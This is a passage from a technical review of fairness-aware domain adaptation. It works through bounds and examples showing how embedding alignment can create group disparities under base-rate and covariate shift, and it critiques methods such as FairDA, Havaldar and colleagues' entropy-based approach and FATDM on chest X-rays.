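Liang and colleagues prove that FairDA reaches demographic parity if its adversarial training finds the best possible solution and two assumptions hold. The first is that the guesses are better than random. The second is that, among people who truly belong to the same group, the guess is unrelated to the embedding that the label classifier uses. They justify the second assumption on the grounds that the two encoders are separate, but both encoders use the same records. If the first misclassifies women who work long hours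 as men, the second may well give those women different embeddings from other women, which would make the guess and the embedding related.

Matching embeddings also causes errors when group proportions differ between domains. Suppose women make up half of the source and 30% of the target. If the embeddings match exactly, the group predictor must label the same share of people as women in both domains, so it mislabels at least some of them. Liang and colleagues recognise this problem and propose estimating the target's group proportions to correct for it. The same problem arises when the encoder is used to predict outcomes, where it can create disparity directly.

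### When one group's base rate rises

In an example with two groups, A and B, an encoder matches each group's source embeddings exactly with its target embeddings. Group A's base rate is the same in both domains, while group B's rises from 10% in the source to 50% in the target. Because the classifier's only input is the embedding, it must predict positives for B at the same rate, p, in both domains.

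A model's error rate is at least the difference between its rate of positive predictions and the base rate. If it predicts positives for 10% of people and 50% are truly positive, it must miss at least 40%. For group B, therefore,

source error + target error ≥ |p − 0.10| + |p − 0.50| ≥ 0.40

No choice of p avoids this. A classifier that makes no mistakes on the source has p = 0.10, so in the target it gets at least 40% of B wrong and finds at most one in five of B's actual positives. The same classifier can be right about everyone in group A. If it is, the gap in true positive rate between the groups grows from 0 at the source to at least 0.80 at the target, even though every population-level distance the developer measured is zero.

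The result is similar for an imperfect model. Suppose it flags 90% of actual positives and 10% of actual negatives in both groups. Its positive rate for B at the source is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. If only the base rate changes and the developer leaves the model alone, its error rate in B stays at 10%, for the reason Asiaee and Aryan give. If the developer instead matches B's embeddings exactly and the classifier keeps its source behaviour, B's positive rate stays at 18% and its target error is at least 32%, so alignment creates the accuracy disparity it was meant to prevent.

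Matching the whole group conflicts with matching its cells. Write P for the distribution of embeddings among B's actual positives and N for the distribution among its actual negatives. If the cells match across domains, B's embeddings are distributed as 0.1P + 0.9N at the source and 0.5P + 0.5N at the target. The difference is 0.4(P − N), which is zero only if P and N are identical, in which case B's embeddings contain no information about the label.

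Stan and Rostami match the pooled population, which loosens the constraint a little. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, both have a base rate of 10% in the source, and the classifier is perfect there. Pooled matching then limits positive predictions to 10% of everyone in the target, although 30% are truly positive. Even if every positive prediction went to B, only 20% of B would receive one, and B's error rate would be at least 30%. The fairness steps tighten the constraint again. If the two groups have the same embeddings within each domain and the domains match overall, each group also matches across domains, and B's minimum error rate returns to 40%.

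The base rates in Stan and Rostami's data changed by similar amounts. In their first Adult split, the published proportions imply that the share of high earners fell from about 26% to 4% among women and from 56% to 14% among men. If training had met all its aims exactly, the source and target error rates would have summed to at least 0.22 for women and 0.42 for men. Stan and Rostami did not report error rates by sex, and the inputs changed too, so their results do not show how much of this error occurred.

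### Bounds that give the direction and bounds that give the size

Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, proved the simplest form of the result for domains, which is that if the source error is zero and the embeddings match exactly, the target error is at least the difference between the base rates, or 0.40 for group B. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the corresponding result for two groups within one domain. The limit on between-group matching described earlier comes from this result. Their proof uses only the triangle inequality and also holds with two domains in place of the two groups.

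Zhao and Gordon also cover imperfect matches. Applied to domains, their result is that the errors in the two domains sum to at least the difference in base rates minus the total variation distance between the domains' embeddings. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to any one set of embeddings. For group B, a distance of 0.10 reduces the lower bound from 0.40 to 0.30, and a distance of 0.40 reduces it to zero. B's embeddings would also be 0.40 apart if the encoder separated the labels perfectly and matched each cell.

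In the experiment on Adult, the base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. Stronger adversarial matching of the two sexes cut the demographic parity gap from 0.189 to 0.028, but raised the sum of their error rates from 0.275 to 0.360. The difference between their error rates hardly changed, from 0.115 to 0.112. A penalty one-tenth as strong had already reduced the parity gap to 0.032 with an error sum of 0.295, so much of the increase in error brought almost no further reduction in the gap.

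Two other theorems are much weaker for the same case. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* gives a bound based on the Jensen-Shannon distance:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

Here d_Y is the distance between the two domains' label distributions, and d_Z is the distance between their embeddings. The bound applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. With base-2 logarithms, base rates of 10% and 50% give d_Y ≈ 0.383. If the embeddings match exactly, d_Z is zero and the bound is about 0.073.

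Pham, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Fairness and Accuracy under Domain Generalization*, cover the same effect in their Theorem 2, for a whole population without regard to groups. With a single source domain it becomes

source error + target error ≥ c / (4K) × (d_Y − d_Z)⁴

where c is the smallest loss for a wrong answer and K is the number of classes. With c = 1 and K = 2, applying it to group B gives 0.383⁴ / 8, or about 0.003. The theorem also covers many classes and several source domains, but that does not explain why the number is so small. For two classes, the simple argument gives 0.40 even when the model outputs probabilities. The fourth power comes from the way the proof converts distances into errors. Pham and colleagues therefore show that matching whole populations can raise the error when base rates differ, but their theorem does not show how large the effect is.

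The experiments suggest that it can be as large as the simple bound allows. Wu and colleagues made artificial data with two classes, split 50:50 in the source and 10:90 in the target. A perfect source classifier with exactly matched embeddings could reach at most 60% accuracy on the target. Adversarial alignment reached 59.1%, whereas a model without any adaptation reached 89.4%. They also trained on all ten handwritten digits from one collection and tested only on the digits 0 to 4 from another. Exact matching would assign half of the test images to the digits 5 to 9, which were not in the test set. Accuracy fell from 74.3% without adaptation to 50.0% with it.

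The damage may appear only after alignment has begun to help. In digit experiments in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, target accuracy rose quickly in the first few iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. A developer without target labels would see only the rising source accuracy and the shrinking distance between domains, and would take both as reasons to continue training.

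Equal base rates do not guarantee success either. The same work constructs a source domain with inputs between −1 and 0, where the upper half are positive, and a target domain with inputs between 1 and 2, where the lower half are positive. The encoder adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs. Both sets of embeddings are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, but their positives are in opposite halves. Any classifier that labels an embedding correctly in one domain labels it incorrectly in the other, so its error rates in the two domains sum to 1. The base-rate bounds are all zero because half of each domain is positive. Before encoding, labelling every input between −½ and 1½ as positive would have classified both domains correctly.

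### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Matching B's embeddings is sometimes the right thing to do. Suppose a model flagged 10% of B at the source and now flags half of B in the target. B's base rate may have risen to 50%, in which case matching hides a real change in outcomes. Alternatively, the base rate may still be 10%, but a new application form may record income differently, making many people in B look like the source's positives. In that case, matching can undo the change in measurement and restore the old accuracy.

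A change in measurement and a change in outcomes can produce identical unlabelled data. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLSbench* that adaptation without target labels has no unique solution unless the developer assumes something about how the data changed. For group disparity, that assumption has to hold for each group. If a change in measurement affects group A while a change in outcomes affects group B, a single rule for the whole population will be wrong for one of them.

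### Reweighting by estimated base rates

Developers commonly reweight the source before matching. If B's base rate rises from 10% to 50%, the developer can give each positive source example in B a weight of 5 and each negative one a weight of 5/9. Positives then make up half of B's weighted source data, as in the target, so matching the whole group no longer conflicts with matching the cells.

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, estimate such weights without target labels. Their method compares the classifier's errors on the source with its predictions on the target. If it finds 90% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives, and it flags half of the target, the target base rate b must satisfy

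0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.5

and so b is 50%. The calculation is correct as long as the classifier's error rates within each label are the same in both domains.

But alignment can change those error rates. If the encoder has already matched B's embeddings without weights and the classifier is perfect on the source, it flags only 10% of B in the target. The formula then returns a base rate of 10%, which makes the mistaken match look correct. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove more generally that when the source error is zero and the match is exact under some set of weights, the estimate returns those same weights, whether or not they are right. Their algorithm updates the weights throughout training, so it may correct them before the match is complete, but the researchers acknowledge that the weights may not reach their true values.

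Weighting did help in their experiments, which made the class proportions in several image datasets more unequal by removing source examples. On a dataset of photographs of office and household objects, ordinary adversarial alignment reached 51.8% accuracy, barely above the 51.3% without adaptation. Estimated weights raised it to 57.6%, and the true weights to 60.9%. Across 100 artificial digit tasks, weighted adversarial alignment always did better than the unweighted version, by an average of 6.6 percentage points.

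However, these weights depend only on the label, which is not enough when base rates change in only one group. In the earlier example, two equally large groups both start at a base rate of 10%, and B rises to 50%. The pooled base rate then rises from 10% to 30%, which is what an accurate estimate would give. If a fairness step also keeps the groups' embeddings alike, a classifier that is perfect on the source predicts positives for 30% of each group. At least 20% of B are then wrongly predicted negative, and at least 20% of A wrongly predicted positive. The groups' error rates can be equal, but people in A are misclassified because of a change that happened only in B. Avoiding this requires a separate estimate for each group, which in turn requires knowing group membership in the target data and having enough people in each group for a reliable estimate.

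### Relaxed matching and a broader test

Wu and colleagues suggest relaxing the exact match, requiring only that no region of the embedding space be more than 1 + β times as common in the target as in the source. Group B's true positives are five times as common in the target, so a perfect match of the cells meets this condition only if β is at least 4. On the artificial data with the 10:90 split, β needs to be only 0.8. All five relaxed methods exceeded 99% accuracy there with β = 4, but three of them did worse than no adaptation with β = 0.5.

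A large β makes the condition easy to satisfy, including in ways that the developer does not want. In group B's case, the encoder could map the target's positives to where the source's negatives are, and the target's negatives to where the source's positives are. Half of the target then falls in a region that held 10% of the source, which is again five times as common. The objective scores this match, which gets everyone in B wrong, the same as the one that gets everyone right. Wu and colleagues give conditions that rule out such reversals, chiefly that each cluster of similar people in the target must overlap with the source before encoding. They wrote that how to ensure the right match in general was an open question. A large β also makes some source error count for more, because their bound multiplies it by 1 + β.

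Garg and colleagues tested the replies more broadly, comparing 13 adaptation methods on 560 pairs of source and target data that covered census income, hospital readmission, images and text. They changed the target's label proportions by varying amounts, while the inputs within each class also differed between domains. Most methods improved accuracy when the proportions stayed the same, but they often did worse than an unadapted model when the proportions changed severely. Methods that do not align domains showed the same pattern. A weighted method from Tachet des Combes and colleagues often failed to beat the unadapted model.

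A simpler correction worked better. Before each round of training, Garg and colleagues balanced the classes, using true labels for the source data and the model's predictions for the target data. After training, they multiplied the classifier's score for each class by that class's estimated share of the target data, then rescaled the scores to sum to 1. This often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when class proportions changed greatly, and made less than half a point of difference when they did not change. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) treats matching within each class as a separate line of research from matching whole domains. A developer with labels from several source domains can extend within-class matching to each combination of group and label.

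Garg and colleagues' correction is meant to improve accuracy, and applying it to each group separately conflicts with demographic parity. Suppose the balanced classifier gives someone a score of 0.60. The corrected score is still 0.60 in group B, where the base rate is 50%, but in group A, where the base rate is 10%, it falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36), or about 0.14. Two people with the same embedding therefore get different decisions because they belong to different groups. If the correction worked perfectly, the model would predict positives for 50% of B and 10% of A, a parity gap of 0.40. A developer who chose between models by their parity gap on the target data, as Stan and Rostami did in part, would tend to reject this accurate model.

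## Covariate shift in one group only

The distribution of inputs can change in one group and not in another, as base rates can. Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness under Covariate Shift*, call this asymmetric covariate shift. They define it as a shift in which group A's input distribution is the same in the source and the target, group B's differs, and the probability of each label given the input and the group stays the same.

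Their example is a model that predicts whether people will click on an advertisement. Small and medium-sized businesses spend less on advertising than large ones, so the training data contain fewer of their advertisements. Once the model is in use, the smaller businesses' advertisements differ more from the training data than the large businesses' do. Group size isn't part of the definition, but Havaldar and colleagues have in mind a small group that the training data cover only in part.

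### Matching groups without labels

The developer in this setting has labelled source data and a few target samples that record the group but not the outcome, so they cannot calculate the equalized odds gap on the target. They can still compare the groups' approval rates and penalise the difference. Havaldar and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that, leaving aside methods designed for shift, only between-group matching can enforce any fairness measure without labels. *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (Rezaei, Liu and colleagues, 2020) also aims for equal opportunity without target labels. Its method assigns the target samples the least favourable labels consistent with source statistics, then penalises the gap under those labels.

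Matching representations between groups without labels can widen the equalized odds gap even when the data have not shifted, as it did in Parikh and colleagues' experiments on Dutch census data. On a modified version of the Adult dataset, it raised the gap from 0.28 to 0.40.

Havaldar and colleagues nevertheless start from between-group matching. The obvious objective is

source prediction loss + λ × distance between the two groups' target embeddings

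The distance is Wasserstein-2, the square root of the mean squared distance that samples move. The failure occurs because the first term uses only source data and the second uses only target data.

### How the match goes wrong

Group A's inputs haven't changed, so its target embeddings lie in the same region as its source embeddings. To match the groups on the target, the encoder moves group B's target embeddings into that region. Group B's source inputs differ from its target inputs, and neither term of the objective requires the encoder to map them to that region too. The labelled examples there may then all come from group A, in which case the classifier learns group A's decision rule and applies it to group B.

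An example with a single input x shows how much damage this can do. The groups are the same size. The encoder leaves x unchanged if it is at most 2 and subtracts 2 if it is greater.

| Samples | Input x | Actual positives | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, source and target | 0 to 1 | above 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Group B, source | 1 to 2 | above 1.5 | 1 to 2 |
| Group B, target | 2 to 3 | 2.25 to 2.75 | 0 to 1 |

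If the inputs are evenly spread, the two groups' target embeddings match exactly. A classifier that predicts positive for embeddings from 0.5 to 1 and from 1.5 to 2 makes no mistakes on the source, so both terms of the objective can be zero. On the target, it classifies everyone in group A correctly. In group B, the positives have embeddings from 0.25 to 0.75, so the classifier labels only half of them positive, along with half of the negatives. Group B's error rate is 50%, and the groups differ by 0.50 in both true and false positive rates.

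This failure occurs because the groups need different rules in the matched region. Base rates play no part, since half of each group is positive in both domains. Havaldar and colleagues show more generally in their appendix that if the match is exact, the shifted group's error is approximately the share of its members on whom the two groups' best rules disagree. In the example, that share is one half.

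Leaving the embeddings unmatched would not have helped group B, because the source has no labelled examples with x above 2. A classifier that extended its rule upwards would predict positive for all of group B and also be wrong half the time. But the developer could then see, without any labels, that the positive rate was 100% in group B and 50% in group A, which would be a warning. Matching removes this warning by making both rates 50%.

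Another encoder could send group B's target positives to the upper half of the region and its negatives to the lower half. It would match the groups equally well and make no mistakes, but both encoders would get the same score on the objective.

### An upper bound on the target loss

Havaldar and colleagues' remedy adds a term that substitutes for the prediction loss on the unlabelled target data. The term uses the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how uncertain they are. With two labels, entropy is zero when the model gives one label a probability of 1, and highest, at about 0.69, when it gives each a probability of 0.5. *Tent* (2020) was an early method that adapted a model to new, unlabelled data by reducing the entropy of its predictions.

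Their Theorem 4.1 connects entropy to the target loss. Let r be the density of source samples at an input divided by the density of target samples there, and let c be the model's expected loss at that input. The target loss is the average of c over the target. Under covariate shift, the source loss is the average of r × c over the target, because multiplying by r turns target frequencies into source frequencies. Therefore

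target loss = source loss + target average of (1 − r) × c

Two inequalities turn the last term into something a developer can estimate. The first is 1 − r ≤ e^(−r), which holds for every r. The second needs an assumption, that the true probability of each label is never more than ε times the probability the model gives it. Then c is at most ε times the entropy H of the prediction, and

target loss ≤ source loss + ε × target average of e^(−r) × H

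The published proof applies the second inequality before the first. This is invalid wherever source samples are denser than target samples, because 1 − r is negative there and the inequality reverses. Applying the inequalities in the order given here proves the theorem.

The factor e^(−r) gives uncertainty the most weight for people unlike those in the source, for whom the labelled data are least informative. The weight is 1 for inputs that never occur in the source, 0.37 for inputs equally common in both domains, and 0.14 for inputs twice as common in the source as in the target.

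The theorem also assumes that the two domains cover the same range of inputs, and that the probability of a label given the input alone stays the same. The definition of asymmetric covariate shift guarantees only that the probability given both the input and the group stays the same. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) separates cases where people with the same inputs have the same chance of a positive label in every group from cases where they don't. As an example of the second kind, suppose that among loan applicants with a certain income, 80% of group B and 40% of group A would repay. If group B's share of these applicants rises from 10% to 50%, the overall share who would repay rises from 44% to 60%, although neither group's repayment rate has changed. Defining r and ε for the input and group together would repair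 the theorem, but the method doesn't do this.

### Entropy instead of importance weights

The standard correction for covariate shift is importance weighting, which multiplies each source sample's loss by 1/r. Samples that are rare in the source but common in the target then count for more. The weighted source loss equals the target loss given enough data, but a few samples with huge weights can dominate it when there is little data.

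Rezaei and colleagues make the same objection and illustrate it with two normal distributions that have the same spread and slightly different means. When the means are d standard deviations apart, the average weight over the target is e^(d²). This grows very quickly with d but is finite, whereas they write that it is infinite. At two standard deviations, 1,000 weighted source samples are worth only about 18 samples from the target.

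The factor e^(−r) can't exceed 1, so no single sample can dominate the entropy term. Havaldar and colleagues prove limits on the sampling error of both importance weighting and their entropy bound. The limit for importance weighting depends on the largest weight and the variance of the weights. The limit for the entropy bound depends on neither, but it does depend on the number of target samples. With 50 of them, ε set to 1 and losses between 0 and 1, one term of that limit is already about 0.63 at 95% confidence. The estimate of the entropy bound is less noisy than the importance-weighted estimate of the target loss, but the bound itself may be well above that loss.

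### The full objective and two training stages

Estimating r directly from 50 target samples is hard, so Havaldar and colleagues train a second network, w, in its place. It receives the embedding z and outputs a number for each person. The full objective, which the model minimises and w maximises, is

source loss + λ₁ × target average of e^(−w(z)) × H + λ₂ × distance between the groups' target embeddings

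The function w must average 1 over the target, and 1/w must average 1 over the source. The true ratio satisfies both constraints because each average is then the sum of one domain's probabilities, which is 1. But a network that outputs 1 for everyone also satisfies them, so the constraints don't identify the ratio. The maximisation picks the permitted function that puts the most weight on uncertain predictions. Since the true ratio is also permitted, the result is still an upper bound, but the chosen w may not resemble the true ratio.

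Training has two stages:

1. For 15 epochs, or passes through the data, the encoder and classifier train on the source alone. This is meant to keep ε small by giving the model reasonable predictions before the other terms apply.
2. For 35 epochs, training alternates between updating w to raise the full objective and updating the model to lower it. Squared penalties enforce the two constraints approximately.

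In practice λ₁ replaces ε, which is always at least 1 because both sets of label probabilities sum to 1. The experiments used λ₁ = 1 on one dataset but values between 0.005 and 0.1 on the other three, so the theorem gives no guarantee for those three.

A fixed λ₁ also understates the loss from confident mistakes. If the model gives the true label a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6, but the entropy is only 0.056. The theorem requires an ε of at least 100 in this case, which raises the bound to 5.6. With λ₁ = 1, the same prediction contributes at most 0.056.

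The one-dimensional example shows this weakness. Its classifier can be certain about group B while being wrong about half of it, so the entropy term is zero whatever the weights. All three terms of the full objective are then zero, so the objective gives no sign of the failure that motivated the remedy. The example breaks the theorem's assumption of a shared range, but allowing a slight overlap would only make ε enormous. Any protection the method offers must come from the first training stage, if that stage leaves group B's target embeddings near source examples with the right labels.

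Havaldar and colleagues tested the assumption about ε by comparing a classifier trained on the source with one trained on the target. The ratio of the two classifiers' probabilities exceeded 5 for at most four people in each comparison. But those people came from the validation set, which has the source distribution, while the assumption concerns people in the target.

### Results when both groups shift

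The experiments used four datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | Groups | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (a processed version) | 2,213 | Men and women | Income over $50,000 |
| Arrhythmia | 452 | Men and women | Irregular heartbeat |
| Communities and Crime | 2,185 | Majority-white and other communities | High violent crime rate |
| Drug | 1,885 | Racial groups | Type of drug consumer |

To create a shift, Havaldar and colleagues projected each dataset onto its first principal component, the direction along which the inputs vary most. They then drew 40% of the examples as the target, with probability proportional to e^(γp), where p is an example's position along that direction. In the main experiments γ was 10, so an example one unit further along was about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn. The target was therefore probably close to the top 40% of the data and overlapped little with the source.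 They gave the method 50 unlabelled target samples and averaged every result over 50 runs.

On Adult, the method had an error rate of about 15% and an equalized odds gap of 0.075. The next table compares error rates on Adult and the difference in error rate between men and women.

| Method on Adult | Error | Difference in error between groups, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.7% | 5.8 |
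| Adversarial between-group matching | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| Training for the worst reweighting of the source | 22.5% | 6.1 |
| Rezaei and colleagues' method | 33.6% | 11.9 |
| Renormalising inputs with target statistics | 63.4% | 11.1 |
| Importance weighting with matching (two versions) | 20.8%, 19.4% | 4.4, 6.7 |
| Havaldar and colleagues' method | 14.8% | 3.0 |

Adversarial matching came within 0.2 points of the full method on the difference between groups, though with more errors overall.

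Most of the improvement on Adult came from the entropy term. Without it, the error rate was 23.8% and the equalized odds gap was 0.131. Matching the groups on the target alone therefore produced more errors than the ordinary network (17.7%), as expected from the argument about misplaced embeddings. Without the matching term, the error rate was 15.0% and the gap was 0.091. Using both terms lowered the gap to 0.075, a difference of about half the standard deviation between runs. Two weaker settings of the matching term gave gaps of 0.098 and 0.099, slightly worse than no matching, and a setting 100 times stronger than the chosen one raised the error rate to 42%. Havaldar and colleagues blame overfitting to the small target sample, in which the smaller group has at most 25 people.

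Results on the other datasets are less favourable. On Arrhythmia, the full method had the smallest gap, at 0.077, but the ordinary network made slightly fewer errors. On Communities, the full method had an error rate of about 35% and a gap of 0.33, although Havaldar and colleagues call that gap very low. Training for the worst reweighting gave slightly fewer errors. Using unweighted entropy reduced the gap to 0.20, but the error rate was 46%, close to guessing.

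On Drug, the gap was 0.002 and the error rate was 32.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.14 points. A model that gave everyone the same label would also have no gap and a very stable error rate, and the published figures do not rule out this explanation.

### Results when one group shifts

In the asymmetric tests, Havaldar and colleagues applied the same sampling to one group and split the other at random. On Adult and Arrhythmia, their method's gap was up to about half that of competing methods with similar error rates. On Communities, the ordinary network and adversarial matching did about as well as their method. On Drug, those two did much worse, but renormalising the inputs with target statistics did about as well.

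They also removed the entropy term on two datasets and kept the matching term. On Drug, including the entropy term lowered the error rate from 35.9% to 31.9% and the gap from 0.076 to 0.006, although the doubt about uniform predictions applies here too. On Arrhythmia, it lowered the error rate from 28.6% to 27.6% and the gap from 0.080 to 0.071, but both changes are well within the spread between runs.

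These tests show that the method can cope with a shift in one group, but they don't isolate the failure in the one-dimensional example. That failure occurs only when the two groups need different rules where their embeddings overlap, and the sampling procedure doesn't control whether they do. A direct test would vary how much the groups' rules differ while keeping the size of the shift constant.

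### Later work and missing group data

The sampling depends only on the inputs, so it guarantees covariate shift, whereas a real change of place or time does not. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that label shift often accompanies covariate shift in real data and that their method does not address it. Asiaee and Aryan handle the case where base rates change by group. They estimate each group's new base rate from unlabelled data and adjust the decision thresholds.

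A constructed shift does not always widen the gap. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) compared models trained on a selected part of each dataset with models trained on unselected data. For an ordinary neural network, selection raised the equalized odds gap on the Adult dataset from 0.25 to 0.32 but lowered it on a law school dataset from 0.46 to 0.35. A small gap after adaptation is therefore little evidence that adaptation helped unless it is compared with an unadapted model's gap on the same split.

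Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Havaldar and colleagues' experiments. *DriftFair* (Hulcelle, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites their method but tests a different one, on census records of home ownership in different US states. Its system looks for regions of the input space that are defined partly by sex or race and in which the model is inaccurate. If the share of new data in those regions grows, the system generates synthetic examples there and retrains the model. The paper also cites a 2024 comparison of fairness methods in which none remained fully robust when the shift in one subgroup was large.

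Research on test-time adaptation, which updates a model on unlabelled data while it is in use, still relies on entropy, but mostly for image recognition and without reporting demographic gaps. *Adaptive Debiasing Tsallis Entropy for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), which uses a modified form of entropy, comes closer by reporting accuracy for the worst-performing group as well as the average. Worst-group accuracy can improve while the gap grows, for instance if the worst group rises from 60% to 65% and the best from 80% to 90%.

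Other results support the concern about confident mistakes. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026), two runs of the same entropy-based method on blurred images differed only in their random seed. They ended with almost the same entropy, 0.247 and 0.241, but accuracies of 45.1% and 34.6%. A developer without target labels would have had no reason to prefer the more accurate model, which had the slightly higher entropy.

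Havaldar and colleagues' matching term also requires a group label for each target sample. *AdapFair* notes that organisations may not have these labels when they use a model, because of privacy concerns, the cost of collecting them or incomplete records. *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes* proposes one weighting method for when group labels are missing in the target and another for when they are missing in the source. Dropping the matching term would also remove the need for group labels, and on Adult this raised the gap only from 0.075 to 0.091. But without group labels, the developer could not measure any group's approval rate on the target or notice that only one group had shifted.

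## Several training domains and an unseen test domain

Most of the methods described so far need some data from the target domain, even if only from 50 people without labels, but sometimes none are available. Pham and colleagues note that most of the US patient data used to build medical models come from California, Massachusetts and New York, with almost none from the other 47 states. Without target data, a developer who has labelled data from several source domains, such as hospitals in three states, can look for an embedding that stays the same across all of them, in the hope that it will also stay the same in a fourth.

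Pham and colleagues gave the first bound on group disparity for a model trained on several domains and tested on an unseen one. They also proved that matching whole populations across domains can raise the error, so they match the training domains separately within each combination of group and label.

### A bound with a term that training cannot reduce

Their bound concerns the equalized odds gap in mean scores, added over the two true labels, so the largest possible gap is 2. The proof has four steps:

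1. For any one source, the target gap is at most the source's gap plus the change in each cell's mean score between source and target.
2. The mean of a score between 0 and 1 changes by at most √2 times the Jensen-Shannon distance between the cell's two distributions.
3. The distance from any source to the target is at most the distance from the target to its nearest source, plus the distance between that nearest source and the source in question.
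4. Averaging over all the sources gives the bound.

The result is

target gap ≤ average source gap + √2 × T + √2 × S

T is the distance between the target and its nearest source, measured on the raw inputs and summed over the four cells. S is the distance between the two sources furthest apart, measured on their embeddings and summed the same way.

Training can reduce the source gap with a fairness term and S by aligning the sources cell by cell. It cannot reduce T, which is measured on raw inputs and so does not depend on the encoder. The proof first derives a version of T for embeddings, then replaces it with the distance between inputs, which is at least as large. The encoder affects the embedding version, but a developer without target data cannot measure it. Pham and colleagues considered limiting it indirectly, by restricting how steeply the encoder's output changes with its input.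 They found that this took a lot of computation and did not improve their models.

T can easily be large. Two normal distributions with the same spread have a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.1 when their means differ by about 0.28 standard deviations. If all four cells shift by that much, the middle term adds √2 × 0.4, or about 0.57, to the limit. If a new hospital's scanner prints a mark on every image, and no source image has that mark, the source and new inputs do not overlap. The middle term is then about 4.7, more than twice the largest possible gap. The bound shows what to align but rarely gives a useful limit for a particular hospital.

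### Which targets inherit the source gap

Pham and colleagues also prove a result without distance terms. If each cell's embeddings have the same distribution in every source, the equalized odds gap is the same in every source and in every target that is a mixture of the sources, meaning a population made by drawing some share of people from each. The shares can differ between cells, because equalized odds compares people within cells. For accuracy to transfer exactly, the sources must also have the same base rates.

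An example with two source hospitals shows how much depends on the word "mixture". One hospital takes upright X-rays and the other takes X-rays tilted by 60 degrees. Each image contains a measurement s of the signs of a disease, spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 among people who have the disease and from 0 to 0.5 among people who do not. For men, the encoder outputs s. For women, whom it can recognise from the image, it outputs

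s − a(60 − a) / 3600

where a is the tilt in degrees. The subtracted amount is zero at both 0 and 60 degrees, so all four cells match exactly across the two sources. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 makes no mistakes in either hospital.

| Target hospital | Mixture of the sources? | True positive rate, men | True positive rate, women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of images upright, 60% tilted by 60 degrees | Yes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
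| All images tilted by 30 degrees | No | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

In the second target, the encoder lowers every woman's value by 0.25, so half of the women with the disease fall below the threshold. A tilt of 30 degrees lies between the two source tilts, but no combination of upright and 60-degree images contains a 30-degree image. An encoder that output s for everyone would behave the same as this one in both sources, so the developer cannot tell from the source data which of the two encoders they have.

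The bound can also differ widely from the transfer result. Suppose that two sources do not overlap in any cell and the target draws half of its people from each. If the embeddings match across the sources, the gap does not change, yet the middle term of the bound is about 2.6. The term is large because the bound compares the target only with its nearest single source, even though the two sources together cover it.

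Exact transfer also doesn't make a model useful. An encoder that gives everyone the same embedding meets the condition, and its gap of zero carries over to any target domain.

### Learning to translate between domains

Pham and colleagues call their method FATDM, short for Fairness and Accuracy Transfer by Density Matching. They could have used adversarial alignment, with one discriminator for each label and one for each cell, but they argue that training becomes unstable as the number of labels and groups grows. FATDM instead has two stages:

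1. Image-translation networks learn to turn an image from one source domain into an image that looks as if it came from another. One network trains on batches of images that share a label, and a second on batches that share both label and group.
2. The encoder and classifier train on the original images, with a penalty on the squared distance between each image's embedding and the embeddings of its two translations.

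The second stage minimises

prediction loss + ω × source gap + γ × distance between the embeddings of images and their translations

If the translation maps images of women with the disease at one hospital exactly onto the distribution of such images at another, and the encoder gives each image and its translation the same embedding, then the embeddings for women with the disease have the same distribution at both hospitals. The method therefore needs no discriminator on the embeddings.

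The guarantee depends on the translation preserving each patient's diagnosis and group, but the training does little to enforce this. The translation network receives the image and the two domain labels, but not the diagnosis or the group. A discriminator checks whether the output looks real and which domain it seems to come from. A translation that made women's X-rays look like men's could pass both checks, although a penalty for failing to recover the original image makes this less likely.

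### Results on chest X-rays

The experiments used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The first task was to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, with men and women as the groups and four age bands as the domains. The second was to detect edema, or excess fluid, with the age bands as the groups. To create the domains for this task, the experimenters rotated the images by 0, 15, 30, 45 or 60 degrees to imitate misaligned machines. In each run, they held out one domain as the target and trained on the others.

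Pham and colleagues compared FATDM with ordinary training on the pooled sources and with six other methods, and gave every method the same fairness term. They varied the term's weight ω from 0 to 10 and plotted each model's error against its gap. They then rescaled both axes to run from 0 to 1 and measured the area under the curve, which is smaller when the trade-off is better.

| Task, error measure and gap measure | Pooled training | Best competing method | FATDM |
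|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly: 1 − AUROC, equalized odds in mean scores | 0.558 | 0.558 | 0.094 |
| Cardiomegaly: error rate, equalized odds in mean scores | 0.631 | 0.491 | 0.244 |
| Cardiomegaly: 1 − F1, equal opportunity in mean scores | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.274 |
| Edema: 1 − AUROC, equalized odds in mean scores | 0.340 | 0.255 | 0.063 |
| Edema: 1 − AUROC, equalized odds in whole score distributions | 0.428 | 0.342 | 0.273 |

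F1 combines the share of positives found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. FATDM had the smallest area in 38 of 40 comparisons, although Pham and colleagues write as if it had the smallest in all 40. On edema, its advantage shrank when they compared the groups' whole score distributions instead of their mean scores.

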